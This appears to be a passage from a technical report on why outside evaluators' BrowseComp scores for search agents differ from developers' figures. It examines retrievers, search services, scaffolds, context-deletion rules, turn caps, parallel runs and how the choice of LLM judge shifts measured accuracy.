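| BM25, first 512 tokens of each result | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B, first 512 tokens of each result | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B, with a tool for opening whole documents | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B, with reordered results | 47.1% |
| All supporting documents in the prompt | 93.5% |

Opening whole documents helps partly because, for 13.5% of the questions, no document that contains the answer has it in the first 512 tokens, so the agent could not read it in a preview. But a model benefits only if it opens the documents. Qwen3-32B, a weaker model, opened one about once every four questions, and its score rose only from 10.4% to 11.7%.

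### What the fixed collection leaves out

The 14-point gain isn't a direct estimate of the gap between two commercial search services, because BM25 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B are far apart in quality and a commercial service is unlikely to rely on either alone. Retrievers of the same general type can be much closer. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026), which introduces a search tool that lets an agent filter pages by their structure, tested six embedding models in the same system, and accuracy ranged only from 34.6% to 38.0%.

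The size of the collection also affects the gap between retrievers. Chen and colleagues added millions of educational web pages, bringing the total to 9.8 million documents, and reran two of their weaker agents. The retrievers kept the same ranking, as they conclude, but the differences shrank considerably. The embedding retriever's lead over BM25 fell from 6.9 points to 1.7 for Qwen3-32B, and from 6.5 to 3.6 for Search-R1, an open model trained for search. Both models score so low that the result may not carry over to GPT-5, but it is a reason to treat 14 points as the retriever's effect in a small collection.

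The selection of questions also removed some of the difficulties of the live web. BrowseComp-Plus omits about a third of BrowseComp's questions, including the 42 that need Google Maps and every question with a supporting page that would not download. Every remaining document is plain text that always loads. BrowseComp-Plus therefore can't measure how much an evaluator's score suffers from blocked sites, scripts or PDFs, or how it is affected by pages that change, disappear or leak the answers. The documents may also favour pages that o3 finds easily, since o3 proposed the first candidates.

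Chen and colleagues report one figure for live search, a score of 59.9% for GPT-5 with the Google Search API. This is closer to the BM25 result than to the 70.1%. They don't describe the setup behind the figure, so page access, result length or a different set of questions could explain the gap from 70.1% just as well as poor ranking by Google.

### Swapping live search services

Evaluators choose between services such as Brave, Tavily and Serper, so a direct comparison of live services would be more useful to them. Two independent studies have made such comparisons and reached different results.

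*Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (2025) reports that one agent solved 57.0% of questions on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, when it searched with Brave, 58.2% with Exa and 64.2% with Tavily. The researchers attribute the differences to the text that came with the search results. Brave took its snippets directly from the pages, while Exa and Tavily supplied summaries written by a language model, and Tavily also generated an answer to each query. The part of GAIA they used has 165 questions, so Tavily's lead over Brave is 12 questions, and chance could account for much of it.

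Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, found almost no difference in accuracy between search services. They gave a GPT-5.4 agent 100 questions from SealQA-Hard, another difficult search benchmark, and changed only the search service, using Jina Reader to retrieve every page. The agent answered 25 questions correctly with Brave, 25 with Tavily and 26 with Firecrawl. Their result format included ranked links and snippets but apparently not Tavily's generated answer, which may be why Tavily's advantage disappeared.

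A near-tie on 100 questions doesn't prove that the services are equally good. The 95% interval for the difference between Brave and Tavily runs from nine questions in Brave's favour to nine in Tavily's. The agent also got different questions right with different services. It answered 44 questions correctly with at least one service, against 26 with the best single service, a gap that Selvam and Ghosh describe as 18 points of headroom. Some of that gap is probably ordinary variation, since they ran each service only once and an agent that used Brave three times would also solve a somewhat different set each time.

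Before the agent opened a page, Brave's search results already contained enough evidence to answer 30 of the questions, compared with 16 for each of the other two search tools, partly because Brave supplied more text. The agent still answered no more questions correctly with Brave, so better search results don't help unless the model uses them.

Neither study used BrowseComp, and Selvam and Ghosh's agent made fewer than three searches per question. The existing measurements therefore don't show how a gap in one service's index affects a run of dozens or hundreds of searches. The gap might matter less because the agent has many chances to find another route, or more if the index lacks the one page that identifies the lighthouse.

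Search companies also publish comparisons, which warrant strong skepticism. LightOn (2026) announced that its own retriever had reached 87.59% on BrowseComp-Plus, 7.59 points above the previous best. Tevatron, an open retrieval project, hosts the benchmark's public results table, which lists the model, retriever and scaffold separately. An entry can differ from the previous best in all three, so the lead can't be credited to the retriever unless the model and scaffold match. LightOn also had good reason to look for the combination that made its product look best.

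### Models trained with other tools

A model may do worse with unfamiliar tools even when the search service is equally good. Developers train search agents by having them attempt many questions and reinforcing the attempts that end in a correct answer. This teaches the model habits that suit its training tools, such as how long to make a query, whether to use quotation marks and how much to rely on a snippet. Quoting an exact phrase can work very well in Google but have almost no effect in an embedding retriever. A model trained with a tool that returns whole pages may also fail to send a second question about the same page to a tool that returns only a summary.

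Some evaluators already adapt their prompts to particular models. Chen and colleagues gave nearly all the models they tested the same prompt, but tested Search-R1 with the prompt used in its training. *LiveBrowseComp* uses one system prompt for most models, but its prompts for Kimi and Seed follow their developers' published examples.

The few measurements are mixed. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues trained some agents on a local collection of documents and others on live web search, then tested both on the live web. The two groups performed equally well, although earlier work had found that agents trained on local search did worse. Agents trained with a weaker retriever also searched more persistently and scored higher on the live web than those trained with a stronger one. Moving an agent to better search than it trained with may therefore do no harm. The experiment doesn't cover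 the opposite move, which an evaluator could be making by replacing a developer's private search system with a cheap public one.

A model doesn't necessarily do best with its own developer's search tool. In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.8 Max on writing research reports. It scored 36.5% with the provider's built-in web search and 47.9% in the researchers' own framework, which could search only a copy of Wikipedia. But the researchers had also built the marking criteria from Wikipedia, so this restriction steered the model towards material that earned marks. The 11-point difference is therefore weak evidence about the tools themselves.

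The clearest sign that a scaffold can suit one model better than another comes from outside search. *GLM-5* lists results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, in two scaffolds, Terminus-2 and Anthropic's Claude Code. Switching from Terminus-2 to Claude Code lowers GLM-4.7's score from 41.0% to 32.8% but raises DeepSeek-V3.2's from 39.3% to 46.4%, so neither scaffold is better for both models. The switch also reverses their ranking, with GLM-4.7 ahead by 1.7 points in Terminus-2 and behind by 13.6 in Claude Code. The GLM-5 model scores 56.2% in both.

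### One scaffold for all models, or the best for each

Epoch AI considers the scaffold the biggest influence on agentic benchmark scores, apart from problems with the service that hosts the model. Its main example is SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix real software bugs. Changing the scaffold there shifts scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI finds the effect especially large for weaker models.

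The effect isn't always that large. StepFun ran Step 3.5 Flash on the same benchmark in three scaffolds and got 74.4% with OpenHands, 74.2% with SWE-Agent and 72.0% with Claude Code. StepFun was testing its own model, so these results may reflect more care than an outsider could take, or training on a wider range of scaffolds.

Epoch AI considers one standard scaffold usually enough for comparing models. Adjusting the scaffold for each model makes the scores hard to compare and tempts the evaluator to tune it to the test by making changes until the score goes up. Epoch AI recommends the leading products, such as Claude Code, for evaluators who want to know what the best available systems can do, because a plain scaffold may limit a model's performance. It acknowledges that both choices have drawbacks in engineering work and reproducibility.

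In one of StepFun's own tests, a standard scaffold may have understated a competitor's ability. On ResearchRubrics, a benchmark of research reports, Gemini 3 Pro scored 50.1 in StepFun's ReAct loop with at most 30 turns, while Google's Gemini Deep Research product scored 63.7. StepFun says Gemini 3 Pro scored low because it relied on its internal knowledge and searched too little. Google's product presumably has instructions and software that make it search more. StepFun's score fairly reflects how Gemini performs in that loop, but it is a poor guide to how well the model can perform in Google's own setup.

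A more elaborate scaffold doesn't always raise average accuracy, though. *Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* (2026) compares two open scaffolds, smolagents and the multi-agent MiroFlow, with Qwen3.5-397B as the model in both and eight runs of every question. On the live web, the share of questions solved at least once rose from 59.0% with smolagents to 66.3% with MiroFlow, while the average score per attempt barely changed. Replacing the live web with a fixed collection lowered the share solved at least once by between two and three points and again made little difference to the average.

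Someone checking a reported BrowseComp score has a narrower purpose than either of Epoch AI's two, and needs the developer's scaffold regardless of its quality. If the developer hasn't released it, the closest substitute is a scaffold with the same kinds of tools and the developer's published prompt. Running a plain standard scaffold on the same questions is also useful, because a large difference between the two runs would mean that the model is sensitive to its tools, which would make a gap from the reported score less surprising.

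A ready-made evaluation package saves work but still needs checking. If browsing is mistakenly left off in Inspect Evals, the score may still look plausible. GPT-5 answered 26.2% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions without a search tool, more than several other models answered with BM25.

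## Setting context handling and the search budget

The same model can score eight to sixteen points higher on BrowseComp when its scaffold periodically deletes the search history. The searches also become much longer, so the gain depends on how many turns the evaluator allows. An evaluator who copies a developer's rule for deleting history but sets a low turn cap may lose much of the gain.

### Why agents stop early

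Long searches sometimes fail because the history fills the context window. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on DeepSeek's open-weight model, estimates that over 20% of its search test cases exceeded the model's 128,000-token window. But Xia and colleagues' plain-loop agents, which had larger windows, stopped on their own.

To find out how they stopped, Xia and colleagues had a judge model read each final answer and the last piece of reasoning before it. The judge sorted the runs into four categories:

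- Give up: the agent states that it can't solve the problem and offers no clear answer.
- Uncertain answer: the agent gives an answer, but its reasoning admits that some clue is unconfirmed.
- Confident answer: the reasoning presents the answer as meeting every condition.
- No answer: the agent reaches the context limit or the turn cap first.

The judge agreed with human experts on 98.7% of 300 runs. The table shows the plain loop's results on BrowseComp, with the answered runs split into right and wrong.

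| How the run ended | Qwen3.5-397B | GLM-4.7 | GLM-5 | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, right | 32.8% | 29.8% | 41.8% | 34.2% |
| Uncertain, right | 2.2% | 4.0% | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Confident, wrong | 11.6% | 8.0% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Uncertain, wrong | 33.6% | 19.6% | 26.2% | 48.2% |
| Gave up | 19.8% | 38.6% | 18.6% | 5.2% |
| No answer | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Confident answers were right 74% to 80% of the time, and uncertain ones only 4% to 17%. So the models' reasoning was a fairly good guide to whether the search had succeeded, but they tended to stop even when it hadn't.

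The difficulty of the questions does not fully explain these failures. Xia and colleagues ran each question five times and grouped the questions by how often the model solved them. Giving up and guessing were common among the failed runs even on questions that the same model solved at least four times out of five, so on those questions the agent was quitting a search it could have finished.

Telling the agent to continue made almost no difference. With up to two such prompts per run, the share of runs that ended in giving up or an uncertain wrong answer fell from 58.2% to 57.8% for GLM-4.7, and from 53.4% to 53.0% for Qwen3.5. Xia and colleagues attribute these endings to failed attempts accumulating in the context. Among runs of similar length, those with more unproductive steps were generally more likely to end inconclusively, but this is only a correlation, since a hard question would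 produce both. Agents do search for longer after old material is deleted from the context, which is better evidence for the explanation.

### What each rule deletes

A search history consists of the question followed by rounds, each made up of the model's reasoning, its tool call and the tool's result. The main rules differ in which of these parts they remove.

With discard-all, the scaffold counts the tokens after every round. Once the total passes a set limit, the scaffold deletes the whole tool history and the agent starts again from the question. DeepSeek sets the trigger at 80% of the context window, or roughly 102,000 tokens.

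Keep-recent, which Zhipu used with k = 5, blanks the tool results from all but the latest five rounds but keeps the earlier rounds' reasoning and tool calls. *AgentSwing* (Feng, Su et al., 2026) tests a similarly named rule, Keep-Last-N, that deletes the earlier rounds, including their reasoning and tool calls.

With summarising, a model condenses the search so far into a short text, and the agent continues from the question and that summary. Xia and colleagues tried three triggers for summarising on BrowseComp: when the history reached 32,000 tokens, after every ten turns, and when half of the last ten turns showed the agent struggling.

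Sub-agents handle each subtask in a separate context, so the main history grows slowly no matter how many pages they read. The model triggers this delegation, while the other context-handling rules run automatically.

*GLM-5* describes a combination in which keep-recent runs all the time and discard-all restarts the search whenever the total context still exceeds 32,000 tokens. Zhipu chose this threshold by trying different values. An evaluator who picks one without testing alternatives should expect a somewhat lower score.

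### One search under two rules

Take the invented lighthouse question again. Suppose that the question takes 1,000 tokens, the reasoning and tool call in each round take another 1,000, and each tool result takes 7,000. The agent works through four rounds:

1. It searches for lighthouse keepers who wrote about seabirds and gets two names.
2. It opens a page about the first keeper, whose island has 4,000 inhabitants, and notes that this island is ruled out.
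3. It searches for dramas filmed at lighthouses.
4. It opens a page that lists three filming locations, one of them Skarrow.

The context now holds 33,000 tokens, which exceeds the 32,000-token limit, so under discard-all the scaffold cuts it back to the 1,000-token question. The agent loses its list of three islands along with its record of the dead end. In its fifth round, it may try the school closure instead and reach Skarrow by a new route, or it may reopen the page about the first keeper.

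Under keep-recent with k = 2, the scaffold blanks the results of rounds 1 and 2, which leaves about 19,000 tokens. The agent still has the three locations and its own note about the first island, so it can check those locations next. The drawback is that the agent also keeps its mistakes. For example, if it had wrongly ruled out Skarrow in round 2, that conclusion would still be in its history.

Combining the rules lets each attempt run for more rounds. With k = 2, every further round adds only about 1,000 tokens, because each new result replaces an old one. The total after *n* rounds is 15,000 + 1,000*n*, which passes 32,000 in round 18. Discard-all alone would have restarted the search after round 4.

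But the combination works only if tool results are fairly short. With k = 5 and the same 7,000-token results, the context passes 32,000 tokens in round 4, before keep-recent has blanked anything. An evaluator who copies Zhipu's two numbers but whose page reader returns long pages could unknowingly run plain discard-all.

### Measured gains

In DeepSeek's own test on BrowseComp, the discard-all strategy raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 51.4% to 67.6%. Summarising preserves more information but reached only up to 60.2%, with searches that averaged 364 steps. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes the efficiency of summarising as relatively low.

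Feng and colleagues ran the same model on 200 BrowseComp questions with the same 128,000-token window and a cap of 400 turns. It scored 43.5% in a plain loop and 58.0% with discard-all. These scores are 7.9 and 9.6 points below DeepSeek's, but the gain from discard-all is similar (14.5 points against 16.2). Most of the gap with discard-all was already present in the plain loop, so something other than the context rule must have caused that part.

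An unusually hard sample of questions is one possibility, though another model in the same test argues against it. Tongyi DeepResearch scored 48.0% in the plain loop, above its reported 43.4%. (This is not really an outside reproduction, since Feng and colleagues work at Tongyi Lab, the Alibaba group that built the model, and their tools may suit it unusually well.)

The 14-point gain in *LoHoSearch* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes from two changes. The plain loop with DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.84% on BrowseComp. Discard-all alone raised this to 67.10%, a gain of 8.3 points. Adding a step that checks, before the agent commits to an answer, whether its recent reasoning satisfies every condition in the question raised the score to 72.87%.

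The extra check targets the uncertain answers that Xia and colleagues often found. It also helped when the scaffold summarised the history, raising the score from 63.90% to 67.81%. On LoHoSearch itself, a harder set of 544 questions built from Wikipedia, discard-all with the check raised the score only from 10.02% to 16.82%. Gains on BrowseComp may therefore be a poor guide to gains on harder benchmarks.

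Xia and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing seven methods on two models. Each method used the same 100 questions, five runs and 100-turn cap as the plain loop. In this table, "keep-recent" keeps the latest three rounds, and "no answer" is the share of runs that ended without an answer.

| Method | Qwen3.5 score | Tool calls | No answer | GLM-4.7 score | Tool calls | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
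| Plain loop | 35.0% | 21.7 | 0.0% | 33.8% | 27.7 | 0.0% |
| Summary at 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 57.7 | 38.0% | 49.0% | 62.8 | 41.6% |
| Summary every ten turns | 46.6% | 53.7 | 38.4% | 44.0% | 65.3 | 48.8% |
| Summary when struggling | 45.8% | 53.4 | 37.0% | 46.8% | 58.6 | 43.4% |
| Discard-all | 44.6% | 40.8 | 17.0% | 46.0% | 46.3 | 10.2% |
| Keep-recent | 43.8% | 40.5 | 4.2% | 42.0% | 50.3 | 5.8% |
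| Keep-recent with summary | 48.2% | 46.8 | 17.6% | 44.6% | 50.1 | 12.8% |
| Sub-agents | 54.0% | 57.4 | 30.4% | 44.0% | 65.8 | 42.6% |

Every method beat the plain loop by 8 to 19 points and used far more tool calls. Most differences between methods are too small to rank them, because scores typically varied by two to four points from run to run. Sub-agents were clearly best for Qwen3.5 but not for GLM-4.7. They were also best for GLM-5, which scored 60.0% with sub-agents, 54.2% with keep-recent plus summaries and 44.6% in the plain loop. Xia and colleagues conclude that stronger agents make better use of sub-agents. That is plausible, but three models are limited evidence for it.

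The best method also varies with the benchmark. Keep-recent was the weakest of the seven for GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp but the strongest on BrowseComp-Plus, where it raised the score from 65.6% to 80.2%. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the method that did best on another benchmark will produce a model's best score on BrowseComp.

Xia and colleagues also varied the length that triggers three of the methods, using Qwen3.5. Each cell shows the score, followed by the share of runs without an answer.

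| Trigger | Discard-all | Summary | Keep-recent with summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 44.6%, 17.0% | 46.6%, 38.0% | 48.2%, 17.6% |
| 48,000 tokens | 43.4%, 3.0% | 45.2%, 26.4% | 45.2%, 5.0% |
| 64,000 tokens | 41.8%, 1.8% | 45.0%, 16.0% | 44.2%, 3.4% |

Trimming earlier gave a higher score with all three methods, but only by two to four points, about as much as scores vary between runs. The effect on unanswered questions is much clearer. Under discard-all, moving the trigger from 64,000 tokens to 32,000 raised the share of questions left unanswered from 1.8% to 17.0%.

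### How the turn cap cuts off long searches

The 100-turn cap made no difference in the plain loop, but with context management, many agents keep searching until they reach it. With summaries at 32,000 tokens, GLM-4.7 gave up or made an uncertain wrong guess in only 1.4% of runs, down from 58.2%, but 41.6% of its runs hit a limit before it answered.

Feng and colleagues separate these effects by writing the score as a product:

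> score = share of runs that finish × share of finished runs that are right

In the plain loop, GLM-4.7 finishes 100% of its runs and gets 33.8% of them right. With summaries, it finishes 58.4% and gets 83.9% of those right, for an overall accuracy of 49.0%. Accuracy on finished runs is higher partly because easy questions finish first, so Feng and colleagues also compare the methods on only the questions that all of them finished. On those questions, accuracy with discard-all still fell as they let the context grow longer before a restart. This is good evidence that long histories harm answers and that the gains don't come only from searching more.

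The product also explains why restarts need a generous cap. If one attempt finishes with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one of *N* attempts finishes is

> 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose each attempt takes 25 rounds and has a 30% chance of reaching an answer. A cap of 100 rounds allows four attempts, for a 76% chance of reaching one. A cap of 400 allows sixteen and raises the chance above 99%. Real attempts aren't independent, since an agent that fails a question once is likely to fail it again, so the true benefit of a higher cap is smaller.

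Outside evaluators often set lower caps on rounds per question than developers do. Xia and colleagues set a limit of 100, while some developers allow about 1,000. DeepSeek's runs with summaries averaged 364 steps, so a cap of 100 would have cut many of them short.

The cap therefore probably explains part of the shortfall in outside scores. This is an inference, because nobody appears to have rerun the same agents with a higher cap. Raising the cap would change only the runs that hit it, so even if all of those runs then found the right answer, the score could rise by no more than the no-answer rate.

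| Model, with discard-all | Score at 100 turns | No answer | Highest possible score with a higher cap | Reported score with context management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 46.0% | 10.2% | 56.2% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.6% | 17.0% | 61.6% | 78.6% |

The cap can therefore account for at most about half of either gap, and probably much less, since the unfinished questions tend to be the hard ones. With summaries, the cap could account for the whole gap, because GLM-4.7's score would rise from 49.0% to the reported 67.5% if 44% of the unfinished runs ended correctly. But Zhipu probably didn't use summaries to get its reported score.

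The score also depends on how runs that exhaust their budget are treated. Feng and colleagues count them as failures, but a scaffold could instead prompt the agent for its best guess. The gain would probably be modest. Only about 17% of GLM-4.7's uncertain answers in the plain loop were right, and at that rate, guesses on 41.6% of runs would add about seven points.

### More runs and more agents

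An evaluator can use more compute on a question by allowing a longer search or by parallel sampling, which means running the agent several times independently and then selecting one answer.

Xia and colleagues ran the plain loop eight times per question and chose the most common answer. Qwen3.5's score rose from 35.0% for a single run to 52.7%, and GLM-4.7's from 33.8% to 52.3%. When they dropped every run in which the agent gave up or gave an uncertain answer, without looking at the reference answers, and voted again, the scores rose to 62.3% and 56.3%. Choosing the run with the fewest turns worked about as well as voting, presumably because an agent that finds the right page early finishes quickly.

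Eight runs of Qwen3.5 use about 174 tool calls per question. One run with sub-agents scored 54.0% with a third as many. Xia and colleagues found that, at equal numbers of tool calls, the best context management method beat plain loops run in parallel on BrowseComp. On xbench-DeepSearch, where agents give up less often, the plain loops did as well or better. DeepSeek found that the discard-all method roughly matched parallel runs on BrowseComp with far fewer steps.

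Checking a BrowseComp answer is much easier than finding it, so it is worth spending part of the budget on verification. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng et al., October 2025), Tongyi DeepResearch scored 69.0% on a sample of BrowseComp questions using parallel runs and a verifier, compared with the 43.4% its developer reports for the ordinary agent.

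Scores from parallel runs are easy to misread. One common measure, pass@N, counts a question as solved if any of *N* runs got it right. On LoHoSearch, Zhao and colleagues measured 9.3% for one run of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 38.3% for pass@16. A user couldn't get the higher score from sixteen runs, because picking out the right answers requires the reference answers. When Zhao and colleagues instead selected the answer in which the model had stated the most confidence, which a user could also do, the score was 24.6%.

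When several agents work together, it is harder to tell how much of the search budget a run has used. If the turn cap applies only to the main agent, its sub-agents can make hundreds of further searches without reaching any limit. The scaffold that Feng and colleagues propose raises a similar problem. Whenever the context gets too long, it tries discard-all, Keep-Last-N and summarising in parallel, continues each branch for a few turns and has the model pick the most promising one. This raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score to 62.5%, from 58.0% with discard-all alone. The abandoned branches also use turns, so counting only those on the chosen path understates the run's total.

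### Comparing scores bought with different budgets

There is a good case for letting an agent search without a cap. A person with a difficult question would not stop after an arbitrary number of page visits, and a low cap can hide the difference between a model that keeps searching and one that stops early. If a developer reports 75.9% for a configuration that others can run, that score shows what the model can do with that search budget.

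Ranking models by such scores can be misleading. Qwen3.5 scored 54.0% with sub-agents, while GLM-4.7 scored 49.0% with summaries and used more tool calls. But Qwen3.5 scored only 35.0% with a plain loop, so comparing that result with GLM-4.7's would make GLM-4.7 look like the better searcher. *DeepSeek-V3.2* argues that benchmark comparisons must account for the computation actually used.

Plotting accuracy against search budget is fairer than choosing one budget for everyone. *DeepSeek-V3.2* and *GLM-5* both include such plots for BrowseComp, comparing context-handling rules at several budgets. Readers can then compare two methods at the same budget and see whether a score was still rising when the developer stopped. If it was, a single reported score mostly reflects the choice of budget.

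The choice of cost measure affects the comparison. Xia and colleagues count tool calls, arguing that token counts leave out the price of searching and that response times vary with the state of the service. But counting tool calls ignores context length, and a call made with 150,000 tokens of history costs more to process than one made with 20,000. Reporting tool calls, tokens and the total bill would cover most of these omissions, although the bill will go out of date as prices change.

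If an agent isn't told the turn cap, an evaluator can run it once with a high cap, record the round in which each answer arrives, and work out its scores under lower caps. This works because the agent's behaviour up to round 100 is the same whether the cap is 100 or 1,000. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, the agent has answered 40 correctly by round 100, 52 by round 300 and 58 by round 1,000. Those are also its scores under caps of 100, 300 and 1,000. Each context threshold, however, needs its own run, because an earlier restart changes everything the agent does afterwards.

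## Grading the answers

Two evaluators can score the same set of BrowseComp answers differently if they use different judges. OpenAI wrote a judge prompt for the benchmark, but evaluators pair it with different models, and some rewrite the prompt. The judge is one of the easier parts of a configuration to check, because evaluators can regrade saved answers without having the agent search again.

### What the official prompt asks for

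The judge receives the question, the agent's full response and the reference answer. *The Benchmark That Tests What AI Agents Can Actually Find*, a blog post that quotes an abridged version of the official prompt, lists four things the judge must write down:

1. The final answer it extracts from the response, or "None" if there is no exact answer.
2. Its reasons for thinking that this answer does or doesn't match the reference. It must not try to solve the problem or argue for a different answer.
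3. "Yes" if the two match and "no" otherwise.
4. The confidence level that the agent gave.

Extracting the answer first prevents some false acceptances. Suppose the reference answer is "Skarrow Light", and an agent discusses it at length but gives "Holm Point" as its exact answer. A judge that follows the prompt extracts "Holm Point" and rejects it, while a judge that only checks whether the response mentions the reference answer would accept the response.

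Deciding what counts as a match is harder. *DAGent* (Liu, Sun and Tan, 2026) prints a longer prompt for BrowseComp-Plus that tells the judge to overlook differences such as name order, missing middle names, extra description and accents. The judge may say "no" only if the answer is factually incorrect, contradicts the reference or lacks essential identifying information. By contrast, the paper's prompt for the Chinese benchmark xbench-DeepSearch tells the judge to mark an answer wrong for any inconsistency or ambiguity.

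The table applies both rules to invented answers. In these examples, the keeper who wrote the seabird book is called Edwin James Tarrick. The verdicts are inferred from the wording of each prompt, since nobody has run these examples through a judge.

| Reference | Agent's answer | Strict rule | Tolerant rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwin James Tarrick | "Edwin Tarrick" | could reject | accepts |
| Edwin James Tarrick | "Tarrick" | probably rejects | depends on whether a surname is enough to identify him |
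| Skarrow Light | "Skarrow Light, a granite tower first lit in 1884" | probably accepts | accepts |
| Skarrow Light | "Probably Skarrow Light, but I couldn't confirm the school" | could reject as ambiguous | probably accepts |
| Skarrow Light | "Skarrow Light or Holm Point" | rejects | should reject, but could accept because the right name is there |
| Skarrow Light | "Phare de Skarrow" | could reject | unclear, since the list doesn't mention translation |

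The judge can't check the date in the third row because the reference contains only a name. The French answer in the last row would pass under the prompt in *CocoonBench* (2026), a benchmark for multilingual search agents, because under that prompt a name counts as the same in any language. But the prompt also requires the judge to reject an answer whenever it can't decide.

The strictest option is to grade without a language model. EvalScope can fall back on tidying the text and requiring an exact match, which would probably reject "the Skarrow lighthouse". *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) reports that exact matching on ordinary trivia questions rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. Accepting any answer that contained a reference answer cut the false rejections to 19 but let in two wrong answers.

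### Which judges people use

Zhipu's team found that BrowseComp scores are sensitive to both the judge prompt and the judge model, and that open-source judges can introduce systematic bias. They chose OpenAI's official prompt with o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, because this combination agreed best with human labels in their case studies. *GLM-5* does not report the size or direction of the effect, so evaluators can't tell from it how much a different judge would raise or lower a score. The team used this judge only for its search-agent tests and used GPT-5.2 for Humanity's Last Exam.

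Other groups also say their grading follows BrowseComp but use different models to grade. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for BrowseComp-Plus. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) cites the "official BrowseComp protocol" and uses GPT-4o. An evaluator who reads only that a developer used the official method still needs to find out which model graded the answers.

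Liu and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini to grade the answers and the more capable GPT-4.1 to settle borderline cases. This saves money, but anyone copying the setup also needs the rule for what counts as borderline. To check the judge, three people graded 50 BrowseComp-Plus answers without seeing its verdicts, and their majority verdict matched the judge's on 98% of them. Agreement was 96% on the Chinese benchmark, where answers can be longer phrases.

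By default, Inspect Evals has each model grade its own answers. A weak model may also be a weak judge, and a model may favour answers that sound like its own. Models are also harder to compare, because each one has a different judge.

Self-grading may do little harm when the answers are short. Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues (2026), in *HyperBrowseComp*, let five GPT-5.6 and Gemini models grade their own answers to 423 hard search questions in 13 languages. Switching to other judges changed accuracy by at most 0.80 points. The question writers aimed for a single short answer and recorded acceptable alternative names, which makes grading easier. All five models were recent commercial ones, so the result may not hold for a small open model.

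### How judging errors change a score

Let *a* be the share of answers that are really correct, *s* the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and *b* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then:

> observed score = *a*·*s* + (1 − *a*)·*b*

Suppose an agent answers 60% of questions correctly. A strict judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones gives it a score of 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.01, or 54.4%. A lenient judge that accepts 99% of correct answers and 6% of wrong ones gives the same answers 61.8%, which is 7.4 points higher. These acceptance rates are illustrative.

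The same two judges affect weak and strong agents differently:

| True accuracy | Strict judge | Lenient judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9% | 15.3% | 5.4 points |
| 60% | 54.4% | 61.8% | 7.4 points |
| 90% | 81.1% | 89.7% | 8.6 points |

Most of the difference between the two judges' scores comes from wrong answers that the lenient judge accepts when the agent is weak, and nearly all of it comes from correct answers that the strict judge rejects when the agent is strong. Under the strict judge, even a perfect agent can't score above *s*, the share of correct answers that judge accepts. OpenAI reports 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, so its judge must have accepted at least 91.5% of the correct answers.

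Feng, Zhang and Chen tested a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts on 384 trivia answers. It rejected 19.8% of the correct answers and accepted 2.7% of the wrong ones. At those rates, an agent that is right 60% of the time would score 49.2%. But the rates are probably much too pessimistic for BrowseComp, whose writers tried to give each question just one answer. Many of the trivia questions had incomplete or outdated reference answers, and a judge that sees only the reference answer will reject a correct answer that isn't included in it.

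### How much judges disagree

The broadest comparison is *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, October 2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and 60 judge designs graded the answers. The designs combined ten models, three prompts of increasing detail and two levels of reasoning effort. On average, the judges graded 96.5% of the answers correctly, with a range from 92.7% to 98.3%.

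A judge that is wrong about 3.5% of answers can move a score by at most 3.5 points, and only if all its mistakes go the same way. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measure the direction of a judge's errors by the share that are false acceptances, which they call leniency. Leniency is different from *b* in the formula. A judge whose only mistake is accepting one wrong answer has a leniency of 100% but a very low *b*.

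Longer prompts made judges stricter. With the shortest prompt, 81.3% of errors were false acceptances, compared with 52.4% with the longest. If the error rate is 3.5% in both cases, the first judge inflates a score by about 2.2 points and the second by about 0.2. Switching from a minimal prompt to a detailed one would therefore lower a score by roughly two points. (This is a rough calculation from averages, and individual models varied a lot.)

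The choice of grading model mattered most. Changing only that model flipped 4.1% of all verdicts on average, though flips in opposite directions partly cancel out in the score. Most answers were easy to grade, and all 60 grader designs agreed on 429 of them. On the 47 most ambiguous answers, changing the model flipped 36.5% of verdicts. Reasoning effort made no significant difference.

The 96.5% is probably too high, because the judges helped define the correct verdicts. When at least 90% of the judge designs agreed, the researchers took the majority verdict as correct, and they settled only the other 47 answers by hand. A mistake that nearly every judge made would therefore count as correct.

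Nobody appears to have published a test of how changing the grading model affects BrowseComp scores. The closest is in *PANINI-DR* (2026), which tests a research agent and four rival systems on 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions. The researchers graded all 750 answers with GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap model, and then regraded them with the more capable GPT-5.6 Terra. Both times, they used the official prompt and took the majority verdict of three passes. Only one verdict changed, which raised PANINI-DR's own score from 73.3% to 74.0%.

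Both judges belong to the same model family and used the same prompt, so they may make the same mistakes. Human review is a better test for such mistakes. In *FineVerify*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 mini as the judge on four search benchmarks, including BrowseComp-Plus. They reviewed 200 of its verdicts by hand and disagreed with one.

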